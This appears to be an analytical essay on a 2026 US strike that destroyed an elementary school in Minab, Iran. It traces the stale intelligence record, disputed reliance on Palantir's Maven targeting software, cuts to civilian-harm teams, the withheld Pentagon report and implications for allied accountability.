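On the first morning, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The building was inside the base until a wall, built between 2013 and 2016, separated the two. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists other changes visible from above, including three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the removal of the watchtowers.

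The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. As the war approached, staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with many others, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

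The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Accounts differ on the number of strikes and the time between them. The officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. Just Security describes three strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the surviving pupils. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts about 40 minutes between two strikes. A munitions expert quoted by Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought the school and the base were hit almost simultaneously. An interval of 40 minutes might have been long enough for someone to examine the first hit and stop the next one.

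The death toll is also uncertain. Stewart and Ali quote an Iranian ambassador who said a few days after the attack that 150 students had died. Later in March, Livingstone reported at least 168 deaths, while Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iranian authorities had told The New York Times at least 175 people had died. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down the final toll of 156 that the prosecutor in Minab announced in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed and lower than several earlier Iranian ones, so he probably wasn't inflating it. The American government has not confirmed any number.

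### Maven's disputed part

People who know the targeting process disagree about how much AI contributed to the attack. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They thought AI might have prevented the attack, since even an internet search would have found the school. Computer-vision software could have compared old and new images of the site, but staff usually requested this only after a person had noticed something odd.

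Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said that the company has added a feature since the attack that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and that the feature has already caught some anomalies.

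These accounts can be reconciled. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it for years. The mistake then carried over into Maven, and some users apparently thought the system had checked the record when it had not. Like the officials who approved the Belgrade target in 1999, they made an error of omission. Maven may have made this error more likely by showing an old record on the same screen as new data.

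Outsiders still can't confirm even this much. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said in November that she had no reason to believe AI was involved in targeting in Iran, "but I need to know that for a fact", according to ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*. In March, Admiral Cooper had publicly praised the AI tools his command was using, so this is a strange position for a senator on that committee to hold nine months into the war.

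Hegseth assured the Senate that humans make the decisions. That is probably true of Minab, where people approved the school as a target, but it does not answer the criticism. It would have been useful to ask what those people had looked at and whether they knew which checks they had to do themselves because the software did not.

### The people who looked for errors

The Pentagon once had specialists whose work included identifying targets that had become schools. In 2022, after an American drone strike killed ten noncombatants in Kabul, the Department of Defense adopted a plan to reduce harm to civilians, with 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The plan's teams helped commanders plan strikes, confirmed that targets were military, and contributed to lists of places not to attack (Michigan Public, 2026).

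Hegseth's department cut these teams by about 90 percent. Bloomberg's sources said the team at Central Command went from ten people to one, though ProPublica counted 16 specialists there before the cuts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few were left and partly because the command had not involved them in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not required.

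Spending five minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken ten people a little over eight hours, or one person more than ten working days. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error, and five minutes might not have been enough. But a recent image of this target showed a playground, and the specialists were supposed to map the homes, schools and clinics around a target.

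The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its review of the plan in May 2026. By February 2025 the Department had mostly completed six or seven of the plan's 11 objectives (the review gives both numbers), and by the end of September it had fully completed none. Some of the delay predated Hegseth. Hiring was slow, and the committee in charge did not assign responsibility for the individual actions until December 2024.

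The inspector general found that two civilian officials, the acting undersecretary for policy and the secretary of the army, proposed shrinking or abolishing parts of the programme in February 2025. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but by then the Army had stopped paying for a central database, the committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. An official at one command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

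Subordinates were therefore acting on what they expected the secretary to want. This is quite an effective form of civilian control, but it leaves no signed order that Congress could question him about. When Gillibrand asked him at a 30 April hearing why he had cut the staff by 90 percent, he replied that no military works harder to protect civilian lives, according to The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth Can't Defend Why He Made It Easier to Kill Civilians*.

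The inspector general warned that the Department may not be complying with federal law on civilian casualties and recommended a plan to ensure that it does. The undersecretary for policy saw no need for one, noting that the programme's main centre still had full-time staff. Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre until he was forced out, called the centre "a shell on paper" and the review a whitewash in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Just Security also questions the inspector general's independence, since the president had dismissed his predecessor. But any bias in the review would presumably favour the Department, which makes the review's criticisms more credible.

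### One known mistake in 13,600 strikes

Losing the database may do more lasting damage than losing the staff. It was due to start operating on 1 October 2025 and would have stored reports of harm from every command in a standard form. Without it, officials have no common place to look for patterns, such as a type of record that repeatedly leads to mistakes.

Admiral Cooper told senators in May that after more than 13,600 strikes, he knew of one incident in which American forces had harmed noncombatants, the one in Minab. When Gillibrand asked about reports that 22 schools and several hospitals had been hit, he said, "There's no way we can corroborate that." He acknowledged that his command had not investigated the reports, according to The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare*.

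One incident in 13,600 strikes is a rate of about 0.007 percent. Airwars, a British group that tracks harm from air strikes, had recorded more than 300 incidents in Iran by then. If all of them were real and caused by American strikes, the rate would be about 2.2 percent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because Israel was also bombing Iran and some of the reports may be wrong. Many of the incidents may also have been lawful strikes on military targets with people nearby. An official deciding whether a targeting system needs a stricter setting can learn little from a range that wide.

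A command that does not look for mistakes will find very few, and the low count also makes officials feel safer than they should. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing harm to noncombatants, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In Feaver's terms, civilian officials themselves lowered the chance of catching a mistake when they made the cuts. His theory mostly assumes that officials want to know what their agents are doing, so it explains less about officials who stop funding efforts to find out.

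Palantir and Central Command have learned a little since. Palantir built its new feature, and Central Command held a symposium in October on reducing harm. But they acted after an attack that killed more than 100 children next to a base that satellites photograph regularly. A mistaken strike on a farmhouse would be unlikely to lead to the same effort.

### The unreleased report

In March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the Minab attack. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said. By September the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, according to Bloomberg's sources. President Trump told Fox News in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. In October, Hegseth's advisers indicated the report would stay secret at least until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times'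 *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

The delay weakens the argument that voters can correct civilian officials. Even Trump acknowledged that the war had probably hurt Republican candidates in the 3 November election, but Americans voted without knowing what government investigators had found about the worst mistake of the war. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said that the Pentagon should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

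In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Just Security had earlier doubted that the Minab strike would meet the definition of a war crime, because nobody in the chain seemed to have known the building was a school. It considered a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, since prosecutors would not have to prove intent to hit a school.

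Only people in uniform can face that charge, which could send an officer to prison for failing to check the date on a record. A civilian official who removed the people responsible for checking could not be tried under the same law. Congress is the main body that can hold such an official to account. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the cuts to the attack. Drafts of the annual defence bill in both chambers would require the Pentagon to hand over its report.

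### Australia and an ally's software

An allied minister may have to answer for a strike while knowing even less about it. Australia often fights in coalitions that depend on American intelligence. In September 2016, its aircraft joined American, British and Danish aircraft in attacking what staff believed were Islamic State fighters near Deir ez-Zor in Syria. The strike killed dozens of fighters aligned with the Syrian government. American investigators attributed the misidentification to human error. No AI was involved, but the Australian government had to express regret for a mistake made largely in an American-run headquarters.

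With a system like Maven, the minister in Canberra would know even less. He could ask his own officers what they saw on the screen, but the threshold, the training data and the age of the records would be secrets held by the American government or Palantir. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data, and people familiar with its contracts say the American government is, so Australia would be relying on an agreement to which it is not a party.

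Australia, unlike the United States, has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to Just Security, the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. An Australian pilot or commander who attacks on an American recommendation is still deciding on an attack, so this duty applies to them.

Australia does have one way to influence targeting. In past coalitions, an Australian officer in the operations centre, known as the red-card holder, could refuse targets on the country's behalf. The government could tell that officer to refuse any target that arrives without the date of its last check and the name of the office that did it. American staff might find this irritating, and some targets would escape. But the officer could apply the rule without access to the software, and it would have prompted someone to ask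 when the Minab target was last checked and by whom.

The joint intelligence base at Pine Gap in central Australia collects information that American forces use. Australian data could therefore contribute to a strike that no Australian officer sees, so none could use a red card to veto Australia's part in it.

### Ignorance, pace, policy or bad data

The school in Minab would not have been on the target list if its record had been correct. The record had been wrong for about ten years, most of that time without time pressure, so it is hard to blame the attack on the pace of the war alone. But the pace removed the last chances to notice the error, in a week when the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike.

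There were so few of those chances because civilian officials chose the scale and timing of the assault and had let the specialist teams shrink. In its memo, Central Command had also warned Hegseth about the cuts, so he cannot easily claim that nobody told him about the risk.

Ignorance played a part, but in the best-documented case, the people who misunderstood what Maven checks were military headquarters staff who worked with it every day. A secretary of defense with no technical background might have shared their assumption, or might have exposed it by asking a naive question.

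In Gaza the evidence points more strongly to policy. If Abraham's sources are right, the army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and decided to use it anyway, while the high command set a casualty limit far above earlier ones. Bad data also contributed, because "operative" was loosely defined. This judgement is provisional because it rests heavily on the accounts of six people, which the Israeli military denies.

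Existing records could settle much of this. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database history would show who last reviewed the school's entry and whether they could have seen the 2019 note. Maven's logs should show how long users spent on the record and what they saw, including whether its age appeared on the screen. The briefing papers that Hegseth and Trump received before the war would show whether anyone told them that most first-day targets would get no review for nearby schools and clinics. For Gaza, the equivalent records are the results of the hand-checked sample, the dates when commanders changed Lavender's threshold, and the cabinet's minutes from October 2023.

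Analysts could test the target database without the logs by comparing each fixed site on the list of first-day targets in Iran with satellite images from the month before the war. If Minab were the only site whose use had changed, the error would look like bad luck in a fairly reliable system. If 20 others had changed too, the database was unsafe to use at that speed, and somebody should have known. Congress would need the classified list to commission such a study, and the Democrats who take over its committees in January will be able to subpoena it.
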